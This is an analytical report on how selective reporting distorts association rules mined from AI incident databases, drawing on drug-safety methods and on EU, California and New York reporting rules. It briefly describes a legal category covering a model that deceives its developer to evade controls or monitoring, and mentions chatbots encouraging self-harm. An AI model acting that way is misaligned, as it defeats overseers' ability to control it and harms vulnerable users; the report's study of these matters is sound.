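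| True rate of B given A | Reporting ratio that lifts it to 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 297 |
| 0.10 | 27 |
| 0.30 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 |

A sevenfold difference can build up from small ones. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a public database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. Biases at these stages multiply. If joint events are only 38% more likely than others to get through each filter, they are about seven times as likely to get through all six.

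So when B is the kind of harm that makes headlines, a confidence of 0.75 against a base rate of 0.30 is weak evidence of a real association. If B were something that attracts little press attention, such as the retail sector, a sevenfold difference in reporting would be much harder to believe and the rule would be more credible. The check is rough in both cases because selective reporting also distorts the base rate.

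### When the odds ratio survives

The odds ratio is the odds of B in records with A, divided by the odds of B in records without A. It uses the same four counts as lift: n₁₁ for both features, n₁₀ for A alone, n₀₁ for B alone and n₀₀ for neither.

odds ratio = (n₁₁ × n₀₀) / (n₁₀ × n₀₁)

Selective reporting multiplies each count by its own reporting probability, s, so the recorded odds ratio is the true one times (s₁₁ × s₀₀)/(s₁₀ × s₀₁). That factor equals 1 when the effects of A and B on reporting probability multiply. In the invented example below, A triples an event's chance of entering the records, B quadruples it, and the two together multiply it by twelve.

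| Kind of event | True number | Reporting probability | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 300 | 24% | 72 |
| A alone | 700 | 6% | 42 |
| B alone | 700 | 8% | 56 |
| Neither | 8,300 | 2% | 166 |

Selective reporting raises the rule's confidence from a true value of 0.30 to 0.63 and lowers its lift from 3.0 to 1.7, but the odds ratio is 5.1 in both the events and the records. An analyst who suspects selective reporting should calculate the odds ratio alongside lift, since it takes no extra data.

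The odds ratio does not correct for every kind of selective reporting, though. A chatbot alone may not be newsworthy, and a suicide alone may not be reported as an AI incident, but a suicide involving a chatbot can become a national story. If joint events had a 48% chance of entering the records instead of 24%, the recorded odds ratio would double to 10.2. The filters described by Mengesha and colleagues multiply, but A and B need not act on them separately, because an editor can respond to the combination.

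Very high reporting probabilities cause the opposite error, because no probability can exceed 100%. Suppose that 20% of events with neither feature enter the records, along with 60% of those with only A, 80% of those with only B and all of those with both. The factor is (1 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.42, so the measured odds ratio is less than half its true value. Fatal crashes of driverless cars may come close to this case, since few go unnoticed.

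### Why harmless events matter

A database that contained every event with at least one harm, and no other events, would be far more complete than any real collection, but its lift values would still be wrong. Leaving out the harmless events changes only one count in the formula for lift, the total N, so recorded lift equals true lift multiplied by the share of all events that involve any harm.

Suppose 10,000 of a million sessions with an AI system involve some harm, and the database contains only those 10,000. A privacy breach occurs in 1,000 sessions, fraud occurs in 1,000, and both occur in 100. Fraud occurs in 10% of sessions with a privacy breach but in only 0.1% of all sessions, so the true lift is 100. In the database, fraud occurs in 10% of all records, so the lift is 1, which indicates no association. If the two harms had been unrelated, they would have occurred together in about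 one session, and the recorded lift of 0.01 would have made each appear to prevent the other.

Confidence remains 0.10 throughout, because every event with A is in the database. The lift also correctly compares one kind of incident with other incidents. An editor can use it to see which harms tend to appear in the same report, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a privacy breach makes fraud more likely than in ordinary use.

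Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described the medical version of this problem in 1946. Each disease gives a person a separate chance of being hospitalized, so two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients. A researcher who studies only patients may then wrongly conclude that one disease causes the other.

Epidemiologists now treat Berkson's bias as a case of collider bias. Miguel Hernán, Sonia Hernández-Díaz and James Robins set out the general account in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (2004), using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A collider is a variable that two arrows point to. Entry into an incident database is a collider because both A and B can cause an event to be recorded. Looking only at recorded events creates an association between A and B, because if a record does not contain A, something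 else must have caused the event to be recorded, and B is then more likely to be present.

Whether the false association is negative or positive depends on how events are selected. It is negative when either harm alone is enough for inclusion, as in the imaginary database, and positive when the press covers only events with both harms. A real collection probably contains both errors for different pairs of items, so no single correction would fix all its rules.

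Confidence is no longer protected from selective reporting when A is a kind of system instead of a harm, because most events with A are then harmless and never enter the database. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the same share held for companion chatbots, a recorded confidence of 0.75 would require a reporting ratio of about 2,000. That ratio would be implausibly high if both kinds of event were incidents, but a database that leaves out ordinary conversations easily exceeds it. The sensitivity check is therefore meaningful only after the analyst has decided which events the true rate covers.

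### What gets an event into a public database

Dramatic, novel harms to identifiable English-speaking victims are among the most likely to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Algorithmic bias that people challenge in court has a moderate chance, as do terrorism cases, which governments may suppress for national security reasons. Slow, diffuse harms in places with little press coverage are the least likely to be included.

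Their case study on self-harm gives an idea of the scale. They estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. Only six of the AIID's twelve matching incidents for that year were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the rest were safety tests and composite stories. Mengesha and colleagues note that such conversations rarely enter a database unless physical harm follows. A rule linking bad chatbot replies to suicide or self-harm would therefore look strong in these records even if very few of the 4 million conversations ended that way. (The estimate is itself rough, since it extends OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot.)

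Reporting probabilities also change over time. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), AIID editor Daniel Atherton attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny and warns against letting present harms become "part of the background noise". A combination may attract less attention as it becomes common, so its rule could weaken in the records while the harm spreads.

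Reporting also varies by language and region. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merges three public databases into 9,001 incidents and warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A single editor can change which regions are covered. When Atherton searched Kosovo's local press, political deepfakes from Kosovo became much more likely to enter the AIID, while similar material from countries whose press nobody had searched became no more likely to.

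A few people supply most of the AIID's material. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that the top submitters were current or former editors. What they read and which stories they choose to submit directly affect which items occur together in the database.

Duplicates work like a reporting probability above 1. If every joint event produces eight entries and every event with A alone produces one, the recorded odds are eight times too high. An error of this size is plausible for the OECD's monitor, which has many duplicate entries. Duplicates also make results look more statistically significant than they are, because a significance test counts each copy as new evidence. Unlike the other biases, this one can be corrected from the records alone, by merging duplicates before counting.

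Sometimes an event enters the database but one of its features doesn't. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Atherton explains that reports about scams on Facebook or Instagram name Meta, their owner, but not the tool that made the fake. Apriori could then find a rule from scams to Meta and miss an equally strong one from scams to a particular video generator. The formula for confidence still applies if we read s₁₁ and s₁₀ as the chances that an event appears in the records with A attached.

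### Companies that report on themselves

A company may know about events that no journalist could find. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. Without that announcement, outsiders might never have connected the attack with the product. But the company decides which cases to announce and may have reasons to prefer some over others.

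AIID editors began marking official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI received more substantial responses than individual users did. If so, records built from company statements would overstate the association between AI failures and business victims.

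US-listed companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the financial filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

The filings mentioned the general type of risk more often, but how often depended on the harm. They mentioned it for 67% of system failures but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In one Alphabet case from November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings covered that type of risk both before and after. In another from the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and no filing mentioned that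 type of risk.

Allmendinger and colleagues think the main reason is money. A crash or a data leak costs the company money, while harm to the public seldom gives anyone a claim against the company. They also found the gap within single companies, so it does not come only from a few candid firms that have many system failures. Mentioning a type of risk is very different from reporting an incident. But if companies reported incidents in the same proportions, a system failure would be nearly 30 times as likely to enter the records as a social harm, well above the sevenfold ratio in the sensitivity check.

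Even a company that wants to disclose everything can report only the incidents it notices. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Harms that build up slowly outside the product may leave no trace in a company's systems.

### What the EU's reporting duty would record

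Mandatory reporting gives companies and the press less choice over which incidents get reported. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have at most 15 days to report after learning of an incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement of EU law.

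Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, which the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) still gives as the general start date. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the Act's main high-risk rules through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

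The text that sets the new start dates does not mention Article 73, so on a literal reading the duty to report already applies. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), applies the later dates to incident reporting too. That reading makes more practical sense because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system. Until they apply, providers probably have no systems that the duty could cover. Useful numbers of these reports are unlikely before 2028.

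Even then, older systems will be missing from the reports. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An old hiring tool that nobody updates could cause the same harm as a new one without anyone reporting it. Apriori would then tend to link the harm with recent systems.

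Some rules would hold only because of which incidents the law requires to be reported. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, since other EU legislation already covers injuries from devices. Every report on these systems would therefore contain both "medical device" and "fundamental rights", and the rule "medical device → fundamental rights" would have a confidence of 1.0. An analyst who did not know about the exemption might conclude that medical AI violates rights but never injures patients.

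The provider also has to judge whether its own system probably caused the harm, because the duty to report depends on a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. This is much easier to judge when a machine visibly malfunctions than when a chatbot may have worsened somebody's depression. The law therefore keeps the attribution filter, with the provider applying it.

### California and New York

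California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version of RAISE adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The definition has four parts. Two cover loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but only if death or bodily injury results. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to notify California's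 emergency services office. According to Sidhu and colleagues, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

In the notation above, the definition sets s₁₀ to zero for the first two kinds of event. A theft of model weights that injures nobody does not qualify under that clause, so the rule "stolen weights → injury" would have a confidence of 1.0 even if most thefts injured nobody. The clause on deception is more useful for mining because it covers events with and without harm. Those records could in principle show how often deception leads to harm, although there may be hardly any of them because there are so few developers.

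Neither state requires the reports to be public, and EU providers also report only to authorities. National authorities must notify the European Commission of serious incidents. Under the Omnibus, some reports go to the Commission's AI Office, including those on systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission could therefore collect many reports for mining. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has a mandate to consolidate the reports or share them publicly, so outside researchers may have to keep using newspapers.

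### Voluntary reports and a common format

Voluntary reporting can collect the near misses that these laws mostly leave out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting in nine US industries and found that few systems combine learning with punishment. People are less willing to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. A voluntary AI scheme might therefore capture many harmless failures and miss those that could lead to a penalty. This would lower a rule's confidence, whereas press coverage raises it.

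Aviation shows that high coverage is possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

Coverage that high puts a limit on the bias. Suppose a register captured 91% of all events with A, and the true rate of B among them was 0.30. If every missing event had A alone, the recorded confidence would be 0.33, and if every missing event was a joint one, it would be 0.23. No pattern of selective reporting could push it outside that range. Rare combinations remain vulnerable, however. With a true rate of 0.05, all the joint events could be among the missing 9%, and the rule would never appear. For AI incidents, nobody knows the coverage even roughly. (Doctors' reports of medicines' side effects have a similar problem, and drug-safety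 researchers have studied it for much longer.)

The OECD's common framework for incident reporting is a shared format with a shared definition of an incident. It is intended as a benchmark across countries and sectors, and it obliges nobody to report. In its draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission wrote that the EU seeks to align its incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible". If authorities used the same items, an analyst could merge their records without mistaking a difference in coding for a difference in harm, but missing events would be no more likely to appear in those records.

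A common format would also make it easier to estimate reporting probabilities by comparing two collections, a method epidemiologists call capture-recapture. Suppose a second database holds 30 joint events, 20 of which also appear in the first, and 60 events with A alone, 10 of which also appear in the first. If the two databases collect events independently, the first has captured about two-thirds of all joint events and about a sixth of all events with A alone. The reporting ratio in the first database is then about 4, and the analyst can divide the recorded odds by it.

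The AIID and the OECD's monitor are a poor pair for judging coverage by overlap, since Mengesha and colleagues think they draw on largely the same news sources. Both miss events that never made the news, so a large overlap would make coverage look better than it is. Article 73 reports will come from providers instead, so they would pair much better with a press-based database. Comparing the two could show which kinds of serious incident journalists miss, although only the authorities could make this comparison.

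### Exposure data

None of these sources counts the events in which nothing went wrong. With exposure data, such as the total number of conversations, decisions or miles driven, an analyst could compare harms with ordinary use.

The self-harm study shows how much selective reporting can change a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the rate of harmful or inadequate chatbot replies to US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The number of these replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the number of conversations in which people sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The AIID's matching incidents, two for 2024 and twelve for 2025, would on their own suggest a rapidly growing danger. The estimate is quite uncertain, as the study's model gives a probability of only 59% that exposure rose while harm per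 conversation fell.

Correcting a rule requires more than a figure for total use. To calculate the rule's true confidence, we need the number of events with A, whether harmful or not, and the number of those that also involved B. To calculate its true lift, we also need the total number of events and the number with B. A company's usage data could contain all four counts if its monitors detect A and B reliably.

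| Source | Events with A and B | Events with A alone | Harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press-based databases | If newsworthy | Less often | No |
| Company disclosures | If the company chooses, or investors would care | Rarely | Occasional percentages |
| Article 73 reports | If serious and linked to a high-risk system | Only if A alone meets the threshold | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE reports | If critical | Mainly deception by a model | No |
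| Voluntary near-miss reports | If reporters feel safe | Yes, in part | No |
| Company usage data | If monitors detect both | Yes | Yes |

The OECD framework is not in the table because it standardises records but does not produce any. The EU may eventually provide the information described in the last column. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The Commission must issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If the template includes how often people use each system and how often each kind of failure occurs, regulators could calculate rates that they cannot get from incident reports alone.

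## Simulations and expert review in drug-safety reporting

Drug safety is the closest field to AI incident reporting in which researchers have scored association rules against some version of the right answer. Doctors, patients and manufacturers who suspect that a medicine has harmed somebody can send a report to a national agency. Each report lists the drugs the patient took and the reactions that followed, which are easily converted into items for rule mining. Manufacturers usually have a legal duty to report, but most other reporting is voluntary. People who take a drug without trouble never appear, so the reports don't show how many people were exposed. The reactions that matter most are often too rare for clinical trials to find. AI incident databases have all of these problems.

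Drug-safety researchers at least have estimates of how many reactions go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. Bai (2025), in *Methodological Challenges in the Identification of Drug-Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting System*, gives British estimates that fewer than 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of non-serious ones are reported. Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, over six years, and only 4% of them reached the national monitoring programme. One Australian centre, by contrast, had reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions. If two hospitals reporting to the same database differed that much, the drugs preferred by the one that reports more could look related to the illnesses it happens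 to treat.

### The measures that agencies use

Regulators use disproportionality measures, which compare how often a drug and a reaction appear together with how often they would be expected to, given the rest of the database. Noguchi, Ueno and colleagues (2018) noted in *A simple method for exploring adverse drug events in patients* that regulators did not use association rules at the time. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) describe the four most common disproportionality measures in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. All four start from the same four counts as the odds ratio, with the drug as A and the reaction as B.

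| Measure | Calculation | Usual threshold | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | Share of reports with B among those with A, divided by the share among those without A | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and 3 reports | UK regulator |
| Reporting odds ratio | (n₁₁ × n₀₀) / (n₁₀ × n₀₁) | Lower 95% limit above 1, with 3 reports | Dutch monitoring centre |
| Information component | log₂ of lift | Lower 95% limit above 0 | WHO's monitoring centre in Uppsala |
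| Gamma-Poisson shrinker | Lift, adjusted towards 1 when reports are few | Lower 90% limit of at least 2 | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

The last two are versions of lift, so agencies already use one of the main measures in association-rule mining. However, agencies add a margin of error and usually look at one drug and one reaction at a time, whereas Apriori also searches larger combinations.

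The choice between these measures seems to matter little. In *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 algorithms on 220 products in seven databases, using a reference set of reactions. Performance depended strongly on the thresholds, but no statistic could achieve appreciably better results than the others.

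### A simulation with known answers

In a simulation, the researcher decides which associations are real, so it is possible to count every hit and miss. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2012), in *Exploration of the Association Rules Mining Technique for the Signal Detection*, created 1,000 artificial databases with 40 drugs and 60 reactions, or 2,400 possible pairs. They drew the number of reports for each pair at random around an expected value:

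expected reports = people exposed × background rate of the reaction × relative risk × reporting probability

The relative risk is the factor by which the drug multiplies the reaction's usual frequency. For about 90% of the pairs it was 1, meaning the drug had no effect. For the other pairs, 237 on average, it was 1.2, 1.5, 4.9 or 10. An average database had 108,337 reports, about 45 per pair.

Wang and colleagues required at least three reports and tried seven values for the minimum lift. Sensitivity is the share of real associations that the rules found, and specificity is the share of unrelated pairs that they left out. The last two columns are calculated from these percentages and the 237 real associations.

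| Minimum lift | Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75.64% | 79.99% | 612 | 29% |
| 1.1 | 71.10% | 86.29% | 465 | 36% |
| 1.2 | 66.86% | 90.83% | 357 | 44% |
| 1.3 | 63.18% | 93.87% | 282 | 53% |
| 1.4 | 60.12% | 95.87% | 232 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 57.74% | 97.25% | 196 | 70% |
| 1.6 | 55.85% | 98.21% | 171 | 77% |

They chose a minimum of 1.2 because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. That sum gives equal weight to a percentage point of each, although unrelated pairs outnumber real associations nine to one. Lowering the minimum from 1.3 to 1.2 finds about nine more real associations but adds about 66 false ones. A safety team with limited time would probably prefer a higher minimum.

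Wang and colleagues report 284 alerts at a minimum lift of 1.2, but the percentages in their table imply 357. The row for 1.3 would fit the reported number almost exactly, so they may have mixed up the two settings. Alternatively, the percentages may cover only pairs with at least three reports, as their comparison with rival methods does. If the simulation's five reporting probabilities were equally common, about a sixth of all pairs would have fewer than three reports, which would explain most of the gap. If the percentages do leave out those pairs, the method missed more real associations than the stated sensitivity suggests. Under either explanation, roughly half the alerts were false.

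Wang and colleagues also compared the methods by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen real association scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Association rules and the Uppsala centre's information component both scored 0.788, and the UK regulator's criteria scored 0.759. The tie is unsurprising because the information component is the logarithm of lift, and logarithms do not change a ranking.

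Redundant rules made up 84% of the raw output in the simulation and 87% in a later test on real reports. Wang and colleagues shortened the list mainly by keeping only rules that led from one drug to one reaction. An analyst of AI incidents could use a similar restriction, such as keeping only rules that lead from one kind of system to one kind of harm, but would then miss the co-occurring harms that the method is supposed to reveal.

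### Biases that the simulation left out

The simulated reporting probabilities ranged from 1% to 9.5%, depending on how long the drug had been on the market and how serious the reaction was. Neither factor is specific to a drug-reaction pair. The simulation therefore left out a bias that is harder to handle, in which a reaction is more likely to be reported because of the drug it is paired with, and even an odds ratio can mislead. The score of 0.788 does not measure how well the rules would perform under that bias.

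Bai examined how reporting on a real pair of drugs changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir has a well-known interaction with the cholesterol drug atorvastatin that can damage muscle. Ritonavir is also an ingredient of Paxlovid, which millions of people took for COVID-19. In the comparison with all other drugs, two of the three measures fell during the pandemic when Bai counted Paxlovid reports and rose when Bai left them out. There is no reason to think the biology had changed. The apparent trend reversed because of a coding decision about whether to record Paxlovid and the older drug under the same item. Coding AI incident reports involves a similar decision about whether ChatGPT and companion chatbots belong under one item.

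The simulation also gave each report a single drug and a single reaction. Real patients often take several drugs, and a harmless "bystander" drug can appear to cause a reaction because doctors prescribe it alongside the drug that does. Dijkstra, Garling and colleagues (2020), in *Adverse drug reaction or innocent bystander?*, simulated such cases and compared 24 measures. Simple hypothesis tests did best when associations were weak and there were few bystanders. LASSO, a form of regression that considers many drugs at once, was the most robust against bystanders, but no method was best in every case. In AI records, Facebook would be a bystander in a rule about scams if the criminals could have used any large platform.

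### Real reports from Shanghai

Wang and colleagues then applied the same thresholds to 24,297 reports that Shanghai's monitoring centre received in 2009. After standardisation, the reports covered 1,512 drugs and 805 reactions. The procedure returned 570 associations, about 10% of them with a lift above 100. Most were already in reference works.

One of the paper's ten typical examples is aspirin and bleeding stomach ulcers, with 16 reports and a lift of 159. Dividing the reports by the lift gives the number expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Here that is 0.1, so coincidence is very unlikely. Another example, isotretinoin (an acne drug) and a skin eruption, has only three reports and a lift of 2.24, so the expected number is 1.3. With that expected number, an unrelated pair would appear together in three or more reports about 15% of the time. Because lift has no confidence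 interval, *The Association Between Dexmedetomidine and Bradycardia*, which mined FDA reports, recommends checking high-lift rules with a disproportionality measure.

For six of the ten examples, including the isotretinoin rule, Wang and colleagues give the date of a 2010 or 2011 bulletin from China's national monitoring centre. They take this as evidence that the method can detect reactions promptly. The bulletins do suggest that the rules identified reactions that officials took seriously. But the paper does not count how many of the other 560 associations led to a bulletin, and a success rate cannot be calculated from ten chosen examples. A later bulletin also does not mean that the reaction was new. One of the six concerns muscle pain from simvastatin, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge earlier research had already reported.

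### Expert review of larger combinations

Harpaz, Chase and Friedman (2010), in *Mining multi-item drug adverse effect associations in spontaneous reporting systems*, used Apriori to search combinations of three or more items, which is its main strength. They analyzed 162,744 FDA reports published in 2008, all with a serious outcome and more than one drug. To make the search feasible, they allowed only drugs on the left of a rule and only reactions on the right.

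They required a support of 50 reports and a relative reporting ratio, another name for lift, of at least 2. They rejected confidence as a filter partly because of the base-rate problem with common reactions such as nausea, and partly because a rare reaction has low confidence even when the drug causes it. They also expected clinical trials to have already found most high-confidence associations. Wang and colleagues left confidence out for a similar reason. An AI analyst who keeps the textbook confidence threshold would have the same trouble with harms that are rare but strongly tied to one kind of system.

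The search produced 2,603 rules, 1,167 of which contained at least three items. A clinical expert reviewed 100 of these larger rules, chosen at random, and judged each drug combination separately from its link to the reactions.

| Expert's judgement | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| Link between drugs and reactions already known | 67% |
| Link not known | 33% |
| Drugs usually given together or for the same illness | 78% |
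| Drugs known to interact | 4% |
| Combination apparently due to confounding | 9% |
| Possible interaction, not previously known | 9% |

The finding that 67% of the sampled rules had a known explanation shows that the rules are far from random. It is weaker evidence that the rules can find anything new, since doctors are more likely to recognise and report a reaction they have heard of. If the sample is representative, about 385 of the 1,167 rules had no known explanation, and somebody would have to investigate each one. Harpaz and colleagues describe the review as tedious but could not validate or interpret the rules without it.

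The 78% figure is more useful for studying combinations. Most of the larger rules reflected known prescribing habits. One rule linked four drugs, including prednisone, to fever with a dangerously low white-cell count, with a ratio of 59. The four drugs are part of a cancer treatment, and according to Harpaz and colleagues, prednisone does not cause the reaction. Apriori included prednisone because it appeared in the same reports as the other three drugs.

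### The varenicline rule

The rule with the highest ratio in the output (2,668) linked varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, and the painkiller Darvocet to abnormal dreams, fatigue, insomnia, memory impairment and nausea. Fifty-two reports contained all seven items.

A ratio of 2,668 is almost exactly 162,744 divided by 61, the highest value possible for a pair of drugs found together in 61 reports (Harpaz and colleagues count 62). A rule reaches its maximum only if the right side never appears without the left, so no report outside those 61 contained all five reactions. This is very odd, because each reaction is an ordinary complaint.

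Harpaz and colleagues pulled the 52 reports and found nearly identical patients. Each was taking at least 18 drugs, and they had the same illnesses and nearly all the same drugs and reactions. The researchers thought an interaction was possible, since both drugs act on the brain, but they also suspected duplicates. Several people may have reported the same patient, or the agency may have failed to link follow-up reports to the original. Duplication is a much better explanation. If the 52 reports describe one person, the rule's true support is 1, far below the threshold of 50.

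Five reactions form 31 non-empty combinations, and the 52 reports support a rule from the two drugs to each combination. All 31 rules would pass both thresholds, so a single patient could account for 31 of the 1,167 larger rules unless the software removed the shorter versions. The duplicate entries in the OECD's monitor could have the same effect. Sorting the rules by lift and reading the reports behind the top ones first is an easy way to find such errors, and it worked here.

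### Tests on drug interactions

A drug interaction is a harm that two drugs cause together beyond what each causes alone, so it resembles the co-occurring AI harms that an analyst would most like to find. In *A New Search Method Using Association Rule Mining for Drug-Drug Interaction*, Noguchi, Ueno and colleagues (2018) searched 374,327 Japanese cases for interactions behind Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. They reported a sensitivity of 99.05% and a specificity of 92.60%.

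These figures measure agreement between two statistical methods, so they are not directly comparable with the far weaker figures of Wang and colleagues. Noguchi and colleagues had no list of real interactions, so they treated the 1,672 pairs flagged by the other method as the truth. They partly concede that the 99% is a rate of agreement. Both methods used the same reports and would share any errors in them. Noguchi and colleagues also calculated every combination directly instead of running Apriori, so they did not measure how much time the algorithm would save.

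Their choice of rule causes a further problem. They wanted to know what drug B adds to the risk of reaction C in people taking drug A, and wrote the rule as B → {A, C}. Its lift is the product of two quantities:

lift(B → {A, C}) = lift(A → B) × (confidence of {A, B} → C) / (confidence of A → C)

They wanted the second quantity. The first only measures how often the two drugs appear together. If doctors prescribe A and B together five times as often as chance predicts, the rule gets a lift of 5 even when B adds no risk.

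In their own results, the epilepsy drug carbamazepine and the antibiotic clarithromycin have nearly the same interaction score with the painkiller loxoprofen under the older method (2.75 and 2.81), but very different lifts (4.77 and 14.28). Clarithromycin's higher lift probably reflects how often it appears in reports alongside loxoprofen. Across all pairs, the two measures were only weakly related, with one explaining 17% of the variation in the other on a logarithmic scale.

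Other researchers have tested interaction methods under stricter conditions, but did not include association rules. Jung and Jung (2024), in *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods*, varied the number of reports. The two methods they judged best found 7% to 21% of real interactions with only one or two joint reports, 19% to 58% with about six, and more than 90% with about 50. Most new combinations of AI harms would have report counts at the low end of that range.

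Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed (2023), in *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation*, tested three methods on 9.2 million FDA reports against a list compiled from other sources, with 4,455 established interactions and 4,544 combinations as negative examples. The methods had areas under the curve of 0.60, 0.54 and 0.46, so the best was only slightly better than guessing and the worst was worse. The method that scored 0.54 builds on the gamma-Poisson shrinker and is therefore related to lift. This result is a better guide to how association rules might perform on real interactions than agreement with another algorithm, though it doesn't prove that they would do as badly.

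### What happens to the signals

A signal is useful only if somebody follows it up. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, traced 56 suspected new reactions that researchers had published after disproportionality analyses. They found no study that confirmed any of them. One was miscarriage with antiviral drugs, and a later study found no association between those drugs and adverse birth outcomes. The rest may include real reactions, but nobody had followed them up.

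Drug-safety specialists have responded with a reporting guideline called READUS-PV. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators agreed on 14 items that a paper should report, plus four for its abstract. The guideline covers how to describe an analysis, not how to carry one out. A commentary, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, calls the guideline's value in reducing false positives speculative until somebody tests it on real studies.

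AI incident databases have an advantage in expert review because their source material is easier to obtain. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that reviewers need the written account of each case, but the FDA does not publish these accounts, and outside researchers may have to request them under freedom-of-information law. Anyone who mines the AIID can usually open the news articles behind a rule the same day.

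### What AI incident data lack

Drug-safety databases in many countries record reactions using a standard medical dictionary called MedDRA. Drug names are less consistent. Harpaz and colleagues found several dozen spellings of the diabetes drug Avandia, and had to reduce 24,641 names to 7,094 before mining. But variant names can be matched to a drug's generic name. AI incident databases use competing taxonomies of harm, and have no equivalent of a generic name for a chatbot whose maker changes the underlying model every few months.

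*Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* drew on 18.3 million FDA reports from 2009 to 2025, not counting 3.4 million duplicates. That is about 12,000 times the 1,498 incidents in the MIT export. Harpaz and colleagues' threshold of 50 reports would be 3.3% of that export and would exclude most combinations, including all of the new ones.

AI researchers also have no reference list of true and false associations, so they cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity for any mining method. They could compile one from court findings, controlled experiments and companies' usage data, but it would need unrelated pairs as well as related ones, and few people publish evidence that two AI harms are unrelated. The choice of pairs would also affect how well a method appears to perform. When Kontsioti and colleagues restricted their list to rare, serious reactions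 that drugs often cause, the area under the curve rose by 0.07 to 0.10 for all three methods. It fell by 0.02 to 0.04 when they kept only the most common reactions. A list of notorious AI cases could similarly inflate Apriori's score.

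## Counts of co-occurring harms in public AI incident databases

An analyst can count how often two codes occur together and compare the result with chance without a reference list, but few people have done this for AI incidents. Nobody appears to have published an Apriori analysis of the AIID, the AIAAIC repository or the OECD's monitor (AIM) yet. The available counts come from researchers who tallied combinations for other purposes.

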